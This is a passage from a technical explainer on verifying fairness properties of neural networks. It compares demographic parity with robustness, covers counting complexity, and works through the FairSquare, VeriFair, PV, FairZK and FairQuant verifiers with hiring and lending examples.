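The result depends on the spread as well as the mean. Programs usually write a normal distribution as two numbers, such as normal(10, 5), and some authors use the second for the variance instead of the standard deviation. We follow Albarghouthi and colleagues, who define it as the standard deviation. If it were the variance, women with a mean of 8 years would get offers 91% of the time, nearly all men would get one, and the second row would pass.

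The rule is the same in every row and never uses gender. Women get fewer offers because they have less experience in the model. A robustness certificate for the rule doesn't depend on the population. For example, in all four populations, the decision for an applicant with 10 years of experience from a college ranked 25th stays the same as long as neither number changes by 5 or more.

### From finding an input to measuring a region

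A robustness query asks whether a region contains a bad input. Demographic parity asks how much probability the accepted region carries, which is an integral:

offer rate of group a = ∫ pₐ(x) dx, taken over all accepted x,

where pₐ is the probability density of features in group a. The rejected region contains everyone with a college rank above 5 and at most 5 years of experience. A single rejected applicant, say with rank 25 and 4 years of experience, proves that the region isn't empty. But that applicant tells us nothing about the ratio, which depends on how many men and how many women the region contains.

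The calculation was easy because the region has edges parallel to the axes, so its probability is a product of two numbers from a table. In the original FairSquare rule, the second condition requires experience minus college rank to exceed −5, which gives the region a slanted edge. No finite set of rectangles fills such a region exactly, so a verifier that adds up the probabilities of rectangles computes lower and upper bounds, which move closer together as it adds more rectangles.

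The protected group in that example is an ethnic minority whose members attend colleges ranked 5 places lower on average. About 9% of them get an offer, compared with about 19% of the other applicants, so the ratio is 0.48. Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the rule to multiply experience by five before subtracting the rank. This raises the ratio to about 0.95, above the 0.9 threshold they set for the example.

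A computer can easily evaluate such integrals with two or three features. A ReLU network with many features divides its input space into a huge number of regions with slanted boundaries. Integrating over even one of them can be difficult, because computing the exact volume of a convex polytope, a shape bounded by flat faces, is #P-hard.

### Why counting seems harder than deciding

The class #P contains counting problems. For a small example, take the formula

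(a or b) and (not a or c).

Its three variables have eight possible assignments of true and false. If a is true, c must be true and b can be either. If a is false, b must be true and c can be either. Four assignments therefore satisfy the formula. We can ask three different questions about it:

- Does any assignment satisfy it? This question belongs to NP, because anyone can quickly check a proposed assignment.
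- How many assignments satisfy it? This belongs to #P, the class of problems that count the solutions to an NP problem.
- Do at least half of the assignments satisfy it? This belongs to PP, the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast randomized algorithm can answer correctly with a probability above one half.

Testing random assignments cannot reliably decide a problem in PP, because the share that satisfies the formula may be only barely above one half. With 100 variables, that share might exceed one half by a single assignment in 2¹⁰⁰, and no feasible number of tests would detect the difference.

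Anyone who can count the solutions can also decide whether any exist, by checking whether the count is zero. Nobody knows an efficient way to count them using only the ability to decide whether any exist. One satisfying assignment proves that a solution exists, but finding four proves only that there are at least four. To rule out a fifth, we seem to need information about all the remaining assignments, and each extra variable doubles the total number of assignments.

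The example formula has at most two literals in each clause. Fast algorithms can decide whether such a formula has a solution, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P. Seinosuke Toda later proved that a fast algorithm for counting would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes that begins with NP. Researchers therefore believe that counting is harder than deciding, although nobody has proved it.

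The threshold question is almost as powerful as the count if we can choose the threshold. In the example, we can ask whether there are at least four solutions, then at least six, then at least five. The answers are yes, no and no, so the count must be four. For n variables, about n + 1 such questions are enough to find the count.

### What the theorems cover

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the counting version of neural network verification. Given a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, the task is to count the allowed inputs that produce an unsafe output. Every input counts equally. The paper assumes that inputs have a limited number of digits, since otherwise the count could be infinite. In its illustration, a small network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, each with two decimal places. Of the 101 × 101 = 10,201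 possible inputs, 8,951 (87.7%) produce an unsafe output.

Marzari and colleagues proved that this problem is #P-complete. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula as a network so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, and counting the unsafe inputs therefore also counts the assignments. This exact match is necessary because, as they point out, the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't always #P-complete. They took the encoding from the original NP-completeness proof, and its repaired version gives the required match.

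The PP result concerns a relaxed kind of robustness. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines a network as ε-weakened robust at a point if it correctly labels more than a fraction 1 − ε of the surrounding norm ball, whose radius is a separate number. Deciding whether this holds is PP-complete. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula, and builds a network for which checking ε-weakened robustness with ε = ½ gives the same answer.

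Both theorems weight all inputs equally and consider a single proportion, whereas demographic parity compares two rates under a population model. Boetius and colleagues define a more general problem, probabilistic verification, which includes both demographic parity and the counting problem of Marzari and colleagues. The general problem must therefore be #P-hard, but demographic parity might not be, since a general problem can have easy special cases.

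Suppose every applicant has n yes-or-no features, each decided by a fair coin flip, for men and women alike. For men, the classifier looks at three of the features and accepts five of their eight combinations, so men's offer rate is 62.5%. For women, it makes an offer exactly when the features satisfy a given formula. Since 80% of 62.5% is 50%, the classifier satisfies the 80% rule exactly when at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula. Deciding whether at least half do is PP-hard, and a ReLU network of moderate size can compute this classifier, so verifying demographic parity is PP-hard even for a population made of coin flips. The formula needs long clauses, because Shyan Akmal and Ryan Williams proved in 2021 that a fast algorithm can decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula when every clause has at most three literals.

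So the extra difficulty comes from asking what proportion of inputs meet a condition instead of whether any do, and a robustness query that asks for a proportion is just as hard. Like NP-hardness, these results concern only the worst case, and they don't rule out good estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 simulated applicants from one group are enough to estimate its offer rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features each applicant has. VeriFair uses this kind of sampling and has a very small probability of giving a wrong answer, while FairSquare is designed to give answers that are certain.

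### When the ratio equals the threshold

Both approaches can run forever, regardless of the number of features, because they narrow the range of possible ratios and stop only when it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. If women's mean experience in the hiring example makes the ratio exactly 0.8, the specification is true, but the verifier never finishes because the range always includes values just below 0.8, however narrow it becomes.

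Bastani and colleagues prove that VeriFair terminates with probability 1 unless the ratio equals the threshold or its denominator is zero. Halving the distance between the ratio and the threshold requires about four times as many samples. In one test, on a network that recognises sketches, the true ratio was about 0.59. VeriFair finished in five minutes with a threshold of 0.85 and in 84 hours with a threshold of 0.60, but it had not finished after 96 hours with a threshold of 0.59.

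The completeness proof by Boetius and colleagues excludes the same case. They consider this a mild restriction, since the user can always make the threshold slightly stricter. If the ratio is exactly 0.8, however, the verifier will correctly report that the classifier fails the stricter threshold, and the user may reject a classifier that satisfies the original specification.

The ratio is unlikely to equal 0.8 exactly, but the strictest version of demographic parity can force a tie with its threshold. If men and women have identical feature distributions and the rule ignores gender, the ratio is exactly 1. A specification that requires women's rate to be at least equal to men's is then true, but no method based on shrinking bounds or samples can confirm it. The tolerance in the 80% rule serves a legal purpose, and it also lets such methods confirm the specification in this case. Robustness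 verifiers that split on ReLU states avoid the problem in principle because they solve a finite number of linear programs exactly.

### Where population models come from

In the FairSquare experiments, the verdict depended on the choice of population model, even among models fitted to the same data. Albarghouthi and colleagues trained small classifiers on a census dataset to predict whether a person has a high income, and imagined an employer using them to set salaries. They fitted three population models to that dataset. The first treats all features as independent. The second is a Bayesian network, which allows some features to depend on others, and the third adds a constraint between two features. A decision tree with four conditions passed under the first model but failed under the other two, even though it doesn't use sex.

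If every feature is independent of sex, men and women have the same feature distribution, and any rule that ignores sex gives them equal rates. Choosing that model therefore decides the result in advance, and the pass gives no information about the tree. This is an extreme case, but choosing 9 instead of 8 for women's mean experience in the hiring example would also change the verdict, and the difference would be much harder to notice.

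Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues suggested in *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) that a government agency could publish a population model, based for example on census data, and that organisations would have to measure the fairness of their programs against it. Employers then couldn't pick a convenient model. But a census describes residents, who may differ from the people who apply for a job. The same paper notes that a mortgage program may be fair for one set of applicants and unfair for another. A national model would give the hiring rule the same verdict for junior and senior posts, and the table above shows how wrong that verdict could be for one of them.

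Bastani and colleagues propose fitting a population model to data, which they say is easy. Software does make the fitting easy, but a well-fitted model describes the people in the dataset, who may differ from the people the program will evaluate. The verification method also limits which models can be used. The verifier of Boetius and colleagues requires an exact formula for the probability of any box of inputs. Bayesian networks of simple distributions provide one, but a neural network that generates realistic applicants generally doesn't. VeriFair requires only samples, so it can use such a network. It can even run without a model, by monitoring decisions about real applicants as they arrive, but then an unfair program may operate for some time before VeriFair detects the problem.

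People missing from the data create another difficulty. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) computes how far a fairness measure could move for each possible share of the population that never enters the data. For a simple version with the hiring rule, suppose the original model describes all the men but only 90% of the women who apply. If the rule would reject all the missing women, the true offer rate for women is 76.0%. If it would accept them all, the rate is 86.0%. The ratio therefore lies between 0.78 and 0.88, so the rule could pass or fail. Missing just 7.5% of the women would be enough to put the result in doubt. Narrowing the range would require information about the missing women from outside the dataset.

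Even when no groups are missing, fairness estimates from a small dataset are unstable. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) repeatedly drew 1,000 people from standard datasets, trained a classifier on each sample and computed its fairness. The results varied widely, especially on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans. Some of this variation arose because each sample produced a different classifier, so the experiment overstates the uncertainty about any one fixed classifier.

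The proposed remedy is to report the worst fairness value over all populations within a set distance of the observed one. In a test with 10,000 models, this worst-case value usually exceeded the true unfairness, as intended. The approach resembles local robustness, with a ball of populations in place of a ball of inputs. The auditor must choose the radius, but can't determine from past data how much next year's applicants will differ from this year's.

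## Census-income networks: how far demographic parity can be verified

Given a population model and a threshold, demographic parity is a mathematical claim that a verifier can try to prove. Researchers have tested many such verifiers on networks that predict income from US census records. Verifying a network with 16 million parameters took less than 12 minutes using random samples, with a tiny chance of error. A 2025 verifier whose bounds are certain to hold could not finish within an hour on a network with ten neurons and eight inputs.

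### FairSquare: adding up boxes

Albarghouthi and colleagues built FairSquare (2017) around boxes, meaning regions where each feature lies in its own range, because the probability of a box is easy to compute. To find the boxes it uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula of logic and arithmetic. For one group's acceptance rate, it works like this:

1. Translate the classifier into a formula that is true for exactly the applicants it accepts.
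2. Ask the solver for a box in which the formula is true everywhere.
3. Compute the probability of that box under the population model and add it to the lower bound on the rate.
4. Forbid any overlap with earlier boxes, and ask for another one.
5. Do the same for rejected applicants, subtracting each box's probability from an upper bound that starts at 1.

FairSquare stops when the bounds for the two groups put their ratio entirely on one side of the threshold.

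For example, suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to more than zero, with both measured in standard deviations from women's average. Women's values follow independent standard normal distributions, so their true approval rate is 50%. The first accepted box holds the 25% of women who are above average on both features, and the first rejected box holds the 25% who are below average on both. The approval rate therefore lies between 25% and 75%. The next two accepted boxes hold women who are at least one standard deviation above average on one feature and between zero and one below average on the other. Each has a probability of 15.9% × 34.1% = 5.4%. With two matching rejected boxes, the range narrows to between 35.8% and 64.2%.

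That is still far too wide. If men's approval rate is 55.6%, the true ratio is 0.90, but proving that it is at least 0.8 requires knowing both rates to within about 3 percentage points. The boundary between approval and rejection is slanted, so some boxes always contain both approved and rejected applicants. On a grid with k cells along each of n features, roughly kⁿ⁻¹ cells touch the boundary, and they hold roughly 1/k of the total probability. Reducing that share to 1% requires k = 100, which gives about a hundred boundary cells with two features and about a trillion with seven. Choosing the boxes carefully reduces the number needed, but it still grows quickly with the number of features.

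The FairSquare networks were tiny. Bastani and colleagues put the largest at 37 parameters, but Boetius and colleagues list hidden layers of only one or two neurons, which would make it even smaller.

### VeriFair: sampling until the answer is clear

VeriFair avoids boxes altogether. It draws random applicants from each group, runs the classifier on them and counts how many it accepts. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed rate p̂ can be from the true rate p after n independent draws:

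P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To keep the probability of a larger error below δ, we need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, this is 14.51/0.0002, or about 72,500 applicants per group. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the network, although a larger network takes longer to run on each applicant. Lowering the failure probability to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the sample to only about 118,600 per group, whereas halving the error requires four times as many applicants.

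An error of one percentage point is small if a classifier accepts about half of all applicants, but large if it accepts very few. Suppose the true rates are 3% for men and 2.7% for women, a ratio of 0.9. To confirm that the ratio is at least 0.8, we need to estimate each rate to within 0.17 points, which takes 2.6 million applicants per group by Hoeffding's inequality. Bernstein's inequality reduces this to roughly 310,000 because it uses the low variance of rare outcomes. If a program can only draw people from the whole population and discard those outside the group, a group that makes up 1% of the population needs a hundred times as many draws.

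Hoeffding's inequality also requires a sample size fixed in advance, but the right size depends on how close the ratio is to the threshold, which nobody knows beforehand. Checking the result after every batch and stopping at the first clear answer raises the risk of a wrong one, because each check is another chance for error. One simple solution is to check after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 applicants and so on, allowing a failure probability of δ/2 at the first check, δ/4 at the second, δ/8 at the third and so on, so that the total stays below δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the eighth check comes after 128,000 applicants and guarantees an error below 0.89 percentage points. This is only slightly looser than the 0.75 points guaranteed by a sample of that size fixed in advance.

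VeriFair uses an adaptive concentration inequality, which holds at all sample sizes at once. Its procedure is:

1. Draw more applicants from each group and update both rates.
2. Compute an error margin for each rate.
3. Divide the lowest possible rate for women by the highest possible rate for men to get the smallest possible ratio, and do the reverse for the largest.
4. Stop if both ratios are on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise, return to step 1.

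VeriFair was faster than FairSquare on each of the 12 largest problems in FairSquare's own benchmark. Bastani and colleagues also ran it on a recurrent network with about 16 million parameters that classifies sketches, and it finished in 697 seconds with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰. VeriFair would take longer if the ratio were closer to the threshold, and it may never stop if fairness only just holds.

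VeriFair only needs to run the network, not access its weights, so it can check a decision tree or an ordinary computer program in the same way.

### Markov chains and stochastic satisfiability

A sampling test can check whether a network satisfies demographic parity, but it doesn't explain the result. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) try to explain it by building a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. In their census example, every path begins at a start state, moves to "male" or "female", and ends at an income above or below $50,000. The verifier runs the network on random inputs, counts the moves and uses the chain to calculate each group's rate. Users can add states for other features or hidden neurons to find which contribute most to a disparity, then adjust the network's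 weights accordingly.

Without those extra states, the chain contains the same group rates that VeriFair would estimate. The method samples inputs uniformly unless the user supplies a real distribution, so any network that ignores sex passes, as with the independent population model in the FairSquare experiments. The reported sample also looks too small. Sun and colleagues use 2,850 paths for an accuracy of half a percentage point with 95% confidence. With about 1,400 people of each sex, that accuracy is possible only if the network gives almost everyone of a given sex the same prediction.

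In 2021, Bishwamittra Ghosh, Debabrota Basu and Kuldeep Meel introduced Justicia, a verifier that uses stochastic satisfiability. In a stochastic formula, some variables are random and the solver sets the others to maximize the probability that the formula is true. Justicia treats the protected attributes as the variables to set and the other features as random. The solver then finds the combination of attributes, such as a particular sex, race and age band, with the highest acceptance rate, and a second query finds the lowest. Users don't have to test each combination separately, even as the number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. Justicia's main targets were decision trees and linear classifiers rather than large neural networks.

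### Branch and bound on probabilities

The verifier of Boetius and colleagues, called PV, keeps FairSquare's boxes but replaces the SMT solver with the fast bounding methods of robustness tools. Ordinary branch and bound discards a region once it has proved it safe. PV also records how much probability the region contains:

1. Start with one box that covers all possible inputs, and with bounds of 0 and 1 on the rate.
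2. Select a batch of boxes with the highest probability.
3. Use CROWN to bound the network's score on each of them.
4. If every input in a box gets a yes, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If every input gets a no, subtract it from the upper bound. Remove both kinds of box from the list.
5. Split each remaining box along one feature, and return to step 2.

In the lending example, CROWN would prove without calling a solver that everyone with income at least one standard deviation above average and savings between −1 and 0 gets approved.

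For demographic parity, PV bounds four probabilities in parallel: that a person is advantaged, that a person is disadvantaged, and, for each group, that a person belongs to it and receives a yes. PV combines these bounds into a range for the ratio and stops under the same condition as FairSquare. It splits a bounded continuous feature in half, rounds the split point for a whole-number feature such as age, and separates one category from the rest for a feature such as occupation. The probability of a box has no simple formula when normal features are correlated, but PV can handle this case by starting from independent normal features and adding a linear layer at the front of the network to produce the correlations.

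Boetius and colleagues reran the FairSquare benchmark, which combines three networks, two fairness definitions and three population models, on a desktop computer without a graphics card. PV took less than a minute to solve each of four problems that FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes. On the problems both tools solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

The word "certain" needs two qualifications. PV does not account for rounding errors when it adds up probabilities, and the proof that PV always finishes does not cover the splitting rule used in the experiments, which is faster in practice. The proof does cover a variant that regularly splits the longest side of a box, and this variant performs about as well.

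### Adding inputs to a census network

Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, to find PV's limits. It uses ACSIncome, a dataset drawn from US census records. Each version of the benchmark has a network with one layer of ten neurons that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The smallest version has sex as its only input, and each larger version adds one more input, such as age, education or weekly working hours. The population model is a Bayesian network fitted to the eight-input data, and the specification is demographic parity between the sexes.

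All the features are discrete, so a computer can also solve the problem exactly by running the network on every combination of values. There are 2 combinations with one input, 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. This enumeration was faster than PV with up to three inputs and slower with more. PV solved each version with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

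The eight-input version is probably feasible on better hardware, since a modern graphics card could likely run such a small network on 2.4 billion combinations in minutes. But the full dataset has ten features, and the two missing ones, occupation and place of birth, each have hundreds of possible values. Adding both would multiply the number of combinations by tens of thousands or more.

Faster solvers would be of limited help. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for mixed-integer linear optimisation problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. In MiniACSIncome, each extra input multiplies the number of combinations by about 20 on average. If the running time grew at the same rate, even a millionfold speed-up would allow only four or five more inputs. Sampling avoids this growth, since a sample of 72,500 men and 72,500 women is enough for an accuracy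 of one point whether there are eight inputs or eighty.

The size of the network mattered much less. Boetius and colleagues tested four-input networks with a single layer of up to 10,000 neurons and others with up to ten layers, and the running time barely changed. However, the larger networks predicted income no better than the small one, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple. Networks that need the extra neurons to predict well could be harder to verify.

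### Comparing the difficulty with robustness

If we require certainty, demographic parity is clearly harder to verify than local robustness. The competition tools in the first section solved 160 of 200 robustness problems on CIFAR-100 networks, which take 3,072 numbers as input, while PV reached its limit at eight input numbers.

The ACAS Xu aircraft collision networks allow a closer comparison because researchers have studied both kinds of question on them. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The 2026 competition winner determined whether any input violates a rule in all 186 of its ACAS Xu problems, within a limit of 116 seconds each. Boetius and colleagues measured the share of inputs that violate one of those rules. The table gives PV's bounds on that share after different running times. The last two columns come from another verifier, ProVe_SLR, which computes the exact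 share and ran on more powerful hardware.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact share | Time for exact share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

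A verifier needs to find only one violation to answer the yes-or-no question for any of these three networks. Measuring the share takes hours because the verifier has to classify nearly all of the probability mass.

The decision boundary explains much of the difference. When a network is locally robust at an input, no boundary passes through the ball, and a single good bound can cover the whole region. Unless everyone gets the same decision, a boundary runs through the population, and a parity verifier has to trace it closely. The best robustness tools split on whether a ReLU is active, which works well with thousands of inputs. PV splits only on inputs, because ReLU splits produce regions with slanted sides, whose probability takes a lot of computation to find.

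Random sampling is faster than PV if we accept a tiny chance of error. After an hour, PV's range for the first network is 0.63 points wide. About 730,000 random inputs give a range of the same width with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and an ordinary computer can run such a small network on all of them in seconds.

Sampling offers no such shortcut for robustness, which is a claim about every input in a region. If one billionth of the ball around an image receives the wrong label, the network isn't robust there, but a test of 145,000 random points will miss that part more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who searches deliberately may still find it. Demographic parity compares averages, so rare mistakes have little effect on it. If a hiring classifier makes a mistake about one applicant in a billion, the offer rate changes by at most one billionth, which matters only if the ratio is almost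 exactly at the threshold.

Demographic parity is no harder to verify than robustness when we can sample from the population and accept a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, even though exact counting is #P-hard.

Boetius and colleagues prefer certain bounds for high-risk uses such as education and medicine. I think that preference makes sense for safety, where a rare failure can kill someone, but not for demographic parity. The chance of a bug in a supposedly sound verifier is much greater than one in ten billion, as the wrong answers in the verification competition show. Errors in the population model are larger still. In the hiring example, leaving 7.5% of the women out of the data put the verdict in doubt, and even a perfect proof would not correct that error.

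### FairZK: bounds from weights and summary statistics

Sampling requires someone to run the model on many people, which is difficult if the owner keeps the model secret. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, propose an alternative based on zero-knowledge proofs. These are cryptographic proofs that a statement about secret data is true, and they reveal nothing else about the data. Proving that the model produced a particular output is slow, and a fairness test needs thousands of outputs. FairZK instead proves a bound on the disparity that depends only on the model's weights and two summary statistics for each feature i:

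- δᵢ, the difference between the two groups' averages;
- Δᵢ, the furthest that anyone's value lies from the average of their own group.

The simplest case is logistic regression, which computes a score z = w·x and converts it to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of this function is never more than ¼. The groups' average scores differ by exactly w·δ, so the probabilities at those two average scores differ by at most ¼|w·δ|. Nobody's score is more than Σ|wᵢ|Δᵢ from their group's average. Replacing each person's score with the average therefore changes a group's mean probability by at most a quarter of that sum. With two groups, the total is

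gap ≤ ¼|w·δ| + ½ Σ|wᵢ|Δᵢ.

The second term limits what the bound can verify, because it measures variation within a group, not differences between groups. Even if the two groups are identical, the bound is below 0.1 only when Σ|wᵢ|Δᵢ is below 0.2. In that case, if the average score is zero, every predicted probability lies between 45% and 55%, so the model barely distinguishes between people.

For deeper networks, FairZK applies a similar argument at each layer, and the looseness accumulates. Zhang and colleagues trained three logistic regressions and three networks on each of three datasets. These are the figures for the model with the largest true gap in each set:

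| Dataset | Logistic regression: true gap | Bound | Neural network: true gap | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (census income) | 0.192 | 10.32 | 0.138 | 98.37 |
| German credit | 0.102 | 11.74 | 0.087 | 2,021.59 |
| COMPAS | 0.232 | 8.08 | 0.249 | 172.99 |

A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, and the smallest of the 18 bounds is 1.17, so every bound would hold for any classifier and none is useful as a certificate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the values exceed 1 and describe tight bounds as an open problem. They suggest using the bound to compare models with the same architecture, because it fell whenever the true gap fell. Between two of the Adult networks, however, the gap dropped from 0.095 to 0.007 while the bound dropped only from 56.99 to 54.79. Some of the agreement also comes from the experiment's design, because they made the models fairer with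 techniques inspired by the terms in the bound.

A model owner could easily manipulate the score. FairZK's logistic regression has no constant term, so if a probability above one half counts as a yes, the decision depends only on whether w·x is positive. Dividing every weight by 1,000 changes no decisions but reduces the bound for the first Adult model from 10.32 to about 0.01. The smaller bound is valid because it concerns average probabilities, which all move close to one half. Demographic parity concerns the gap in yes-or-no decisions, which stays the same.

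Better mathematics can't fully solve this, because the summary statistics leave out too much. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.1, while in the other group 90% score −0.01 and 10% score 1.09. Both groups' scores average 0.1, and their average probabilities are 52.5% and 52.3%. But with a cutoff at zero, the model accepts all of the first group and only 10% of the second. Any valid bound on decisions that uses only averages and maximum deviations must allow for such cases.

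In reviewing related work, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified but Private* that proofs of global fairness from aggregated statistics produce "weaker bounds". Their system, PANDA, proves local robustness without revealing the weights. It takes about five minutes to produce a proof for networks with 2.9 million parameters, and the recipient can check the proof in about ten seconds. FairZK is faster for its size, at 343 seconds for 47 million parameters, but a PANDA proof rules out something that could actually happen. The comparison is not quite fair to FairZK, because its bounds have to cover the full range of the population, while PANDA's cover only a small ball around one input, where layer-by-layer bounds remain fairly tight.

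An auditor can also use sampling when the model is secret. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, test the decisions a company makes about real clients, since a model fair on a fixed dataset may not be fair on the people who later use it. Zhang and colleagues report that this method needs 7,600 proofs of individual outputs instead of a million. Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *AudiFair*, combine zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, a protocol for agreeing on random numbers that neither side can control. For 10,000 people and a model made of 100 small decision trees, the owner takes 42 seconds to produce the proof and the auditor takes 2 seconds to check it. If half of a random sample of that size comes from each group, then by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate of each group's rate is within 1.9 points of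 the true rate with 95% confidence. This guarantee is much weaker than VeriFair's, but it is enough to detect a gap as large as the Adult network's 13.8 points, for which FairZK's bound was 98.37.

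## Flipping a protected attribute: proving that it never changes a decision

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity and still use sex against individual people, as long as it favours women in some cases and men in others. Dependency fairness rules this out. It requires that two people who differ only in the protected attribute always receive the same decision. If s is the protected attribute and x contains all the other features, the specification is

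f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every x and every pair of values s and s′.

To prove that flipping a protected attribute never changes a decision, a verifier needs only the network and the range of values that each feature can take. The property doesn't involve a population, true outcomes or a threshold.

Many verification papers use other names for this definition. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) and *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) call it individual fairness, while Tumlin and colleagues call it counterfactual fairness. Both terms also have other meanings, which are usually stricter. Individual fairness normally compares people under a similarity metric, and counterfactual fairness accounts for the attribute's causal effects on other features. A paper that reports "verified individual fairness" may therefore have proved much less than a reader expects.

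### Two runs of the same network

It is easy to check a single person by running the network once for each value of the protected attribute and comparing the decisions. The specification is hard to verify because it covers every possible person. The German credit dataset describes 1,000 people, but Kim and colleagues put the number of possible combinations of its features at more than 435 trillion.

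Dependency fairness also differs from local robustness in how many runs of the network it takes to show a violation. A robustness query fixes the reference input x₀ and its label, so a single run on a nearby input can reveal a violation. A violation of dependency fairness only appears when one decision is compared with another. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) uses the term hyperproperty for a specification that relates several runs of the same network. Dependency fairness is a 2-safety property, meaning that two runs are always enough to show a violation.

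Dependency fairness compares each person only with versions of themselves that have a different protected attribute, which avoids two problems with extending robustness to all applicants. A robustness ball wide enough to cover every applicant would require them all to receive the same label as x₀, so a lender would have to approve everyone or no one. Requiring robustness in a small ball around every point would rule out any classifier that uses both labels, because such a classifier has a decision boundary.

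The standard solution is to build a larger network from two copies of the original. The copies have the same weights and share every input except the protected attribute, which is 0 for one copy and 1 for the other. The verifier then looks for an input that gives the two copies scores of opposite signs. Boetius and Leue describe a general version, in which one small hand-built network generates the pair of inputs and another combines the two scores into a single number that is negative exactly when the pair violates the specification. For scores y and y′, a suitable formula is

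max(min(y, y′), min(−y, −y′)).

ReLUs can compute the maximum, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. A verifier that accepts general network graphs can then treat the whole assembly as one network with one output.

The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, so n neurons can give up to 4ⁿ combinations of states instead of 2ⁿ. Finding a violation is still in NP, as with robustness, because one can guess the state of every ReLU and solve a linear program. It is also NP-hard. For any 3-SAT formula, one can build a network that gives a yes only to inputs that encode a satisfying assignment. Subtracting a large constant from its score when s = 0 gives everyone with s = 0 a no, so the network violates dependency fairness exactly when the formula has a solution. Refuting dependency fairness is about as hard as refuting robustness, and probably easier in the worst case than checking demographic parity,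 which is PP-hard.

### A hiring network with 60 applicants

Kim and colleagues illustrate their verifier, FairQuant, with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score i from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and m, which is 1 for men and 0 for women. There are two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2i + 0.5m + 1.2e)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2i + 0.7m + 0.4e)

The applicant gets an offer if the output, 0.2h₁ − h₂, is above zero. The 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 possible applicants form 30 pairs, each a man and a woman with the same interview score and experience.

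FairQuant computes one range of outputs for the women in a region and another for the men. If both ranges lie above zero, or both below, everyone in the region gets the same decision and the region is certified. If one range lies above zero and the other below, every pair in the region violates the specification. In any other case, FairQuant splits the region and tries again:

1. For all 60 applicants, the output lies between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so the first pass is undecided.
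2. FairQuant estimates how much each feature can move the output by multiplying its largest possible slope by its range. This gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so it splits on the interview score.
3. For scores of 4 and 5, the output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. All of them get an offer, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs.
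4. Scores of 1 to 3 are still undecided. Another split certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3 and leaves 12 pairs open.

With so few applicants, we can also calculate every output directly. The man and the woman get the same decision in 24 of the 30 pairs, and in the other 6 only the woman gets an offer. For example, with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the output is 0.12 for the woman and −0.48 for the man. No amount of splitting could therefore certify more than 80% of the pairs.

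This example hides a weakness in FairQuant's test. The test compares the range for all women in a region with the range for all men, instead of comparing each woman with the man who shares her other features. Suppose a network ignores sex and some features are continuous. The two ranges are identical, but both include zero in any region that the decision boundary crosses. FairQuant would leave those regions undecided even though the network is perfectly fair by this definition. The certified share is a valid lower bound, but the undecided remainder doesn't measure unfairness.

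### What verifiers found on four datasets

The first verifier for dependency fairness was Libra, which Caterina Urban and colleagues presented in 2020. Kim and colleagues report that Libra took several hours on a network with 20 hidden neurons, even with multiple processors. Biswas and Rajan then built Fairify around an SMT solver, the kind of program that FairSquare also uses. Given the two-copy formula and 30 hours per network, the solver alone settled only one of their 25 networks. Fairify makes the problem smaller first:

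1. Cut the range of each feature into pieces, which divides the input space into boxes. This gives 16,000 boxes for the Adult census data, 510 for the Bank marketing data and 201 for German credit.
2. Use interval bounds to find neurons that are inactive everywhere in a box, and remove them from that box's copy of the network. Check the remaining neurons one at a time with the solver to find more.
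3. Give the solver 100 seconds to find a violating pair in the box or prove that there is none.
4. If it doesn't finish, also remove neurons that were never active in 1,000 random runs and whose values were small, and give the solver another 100 seconds.

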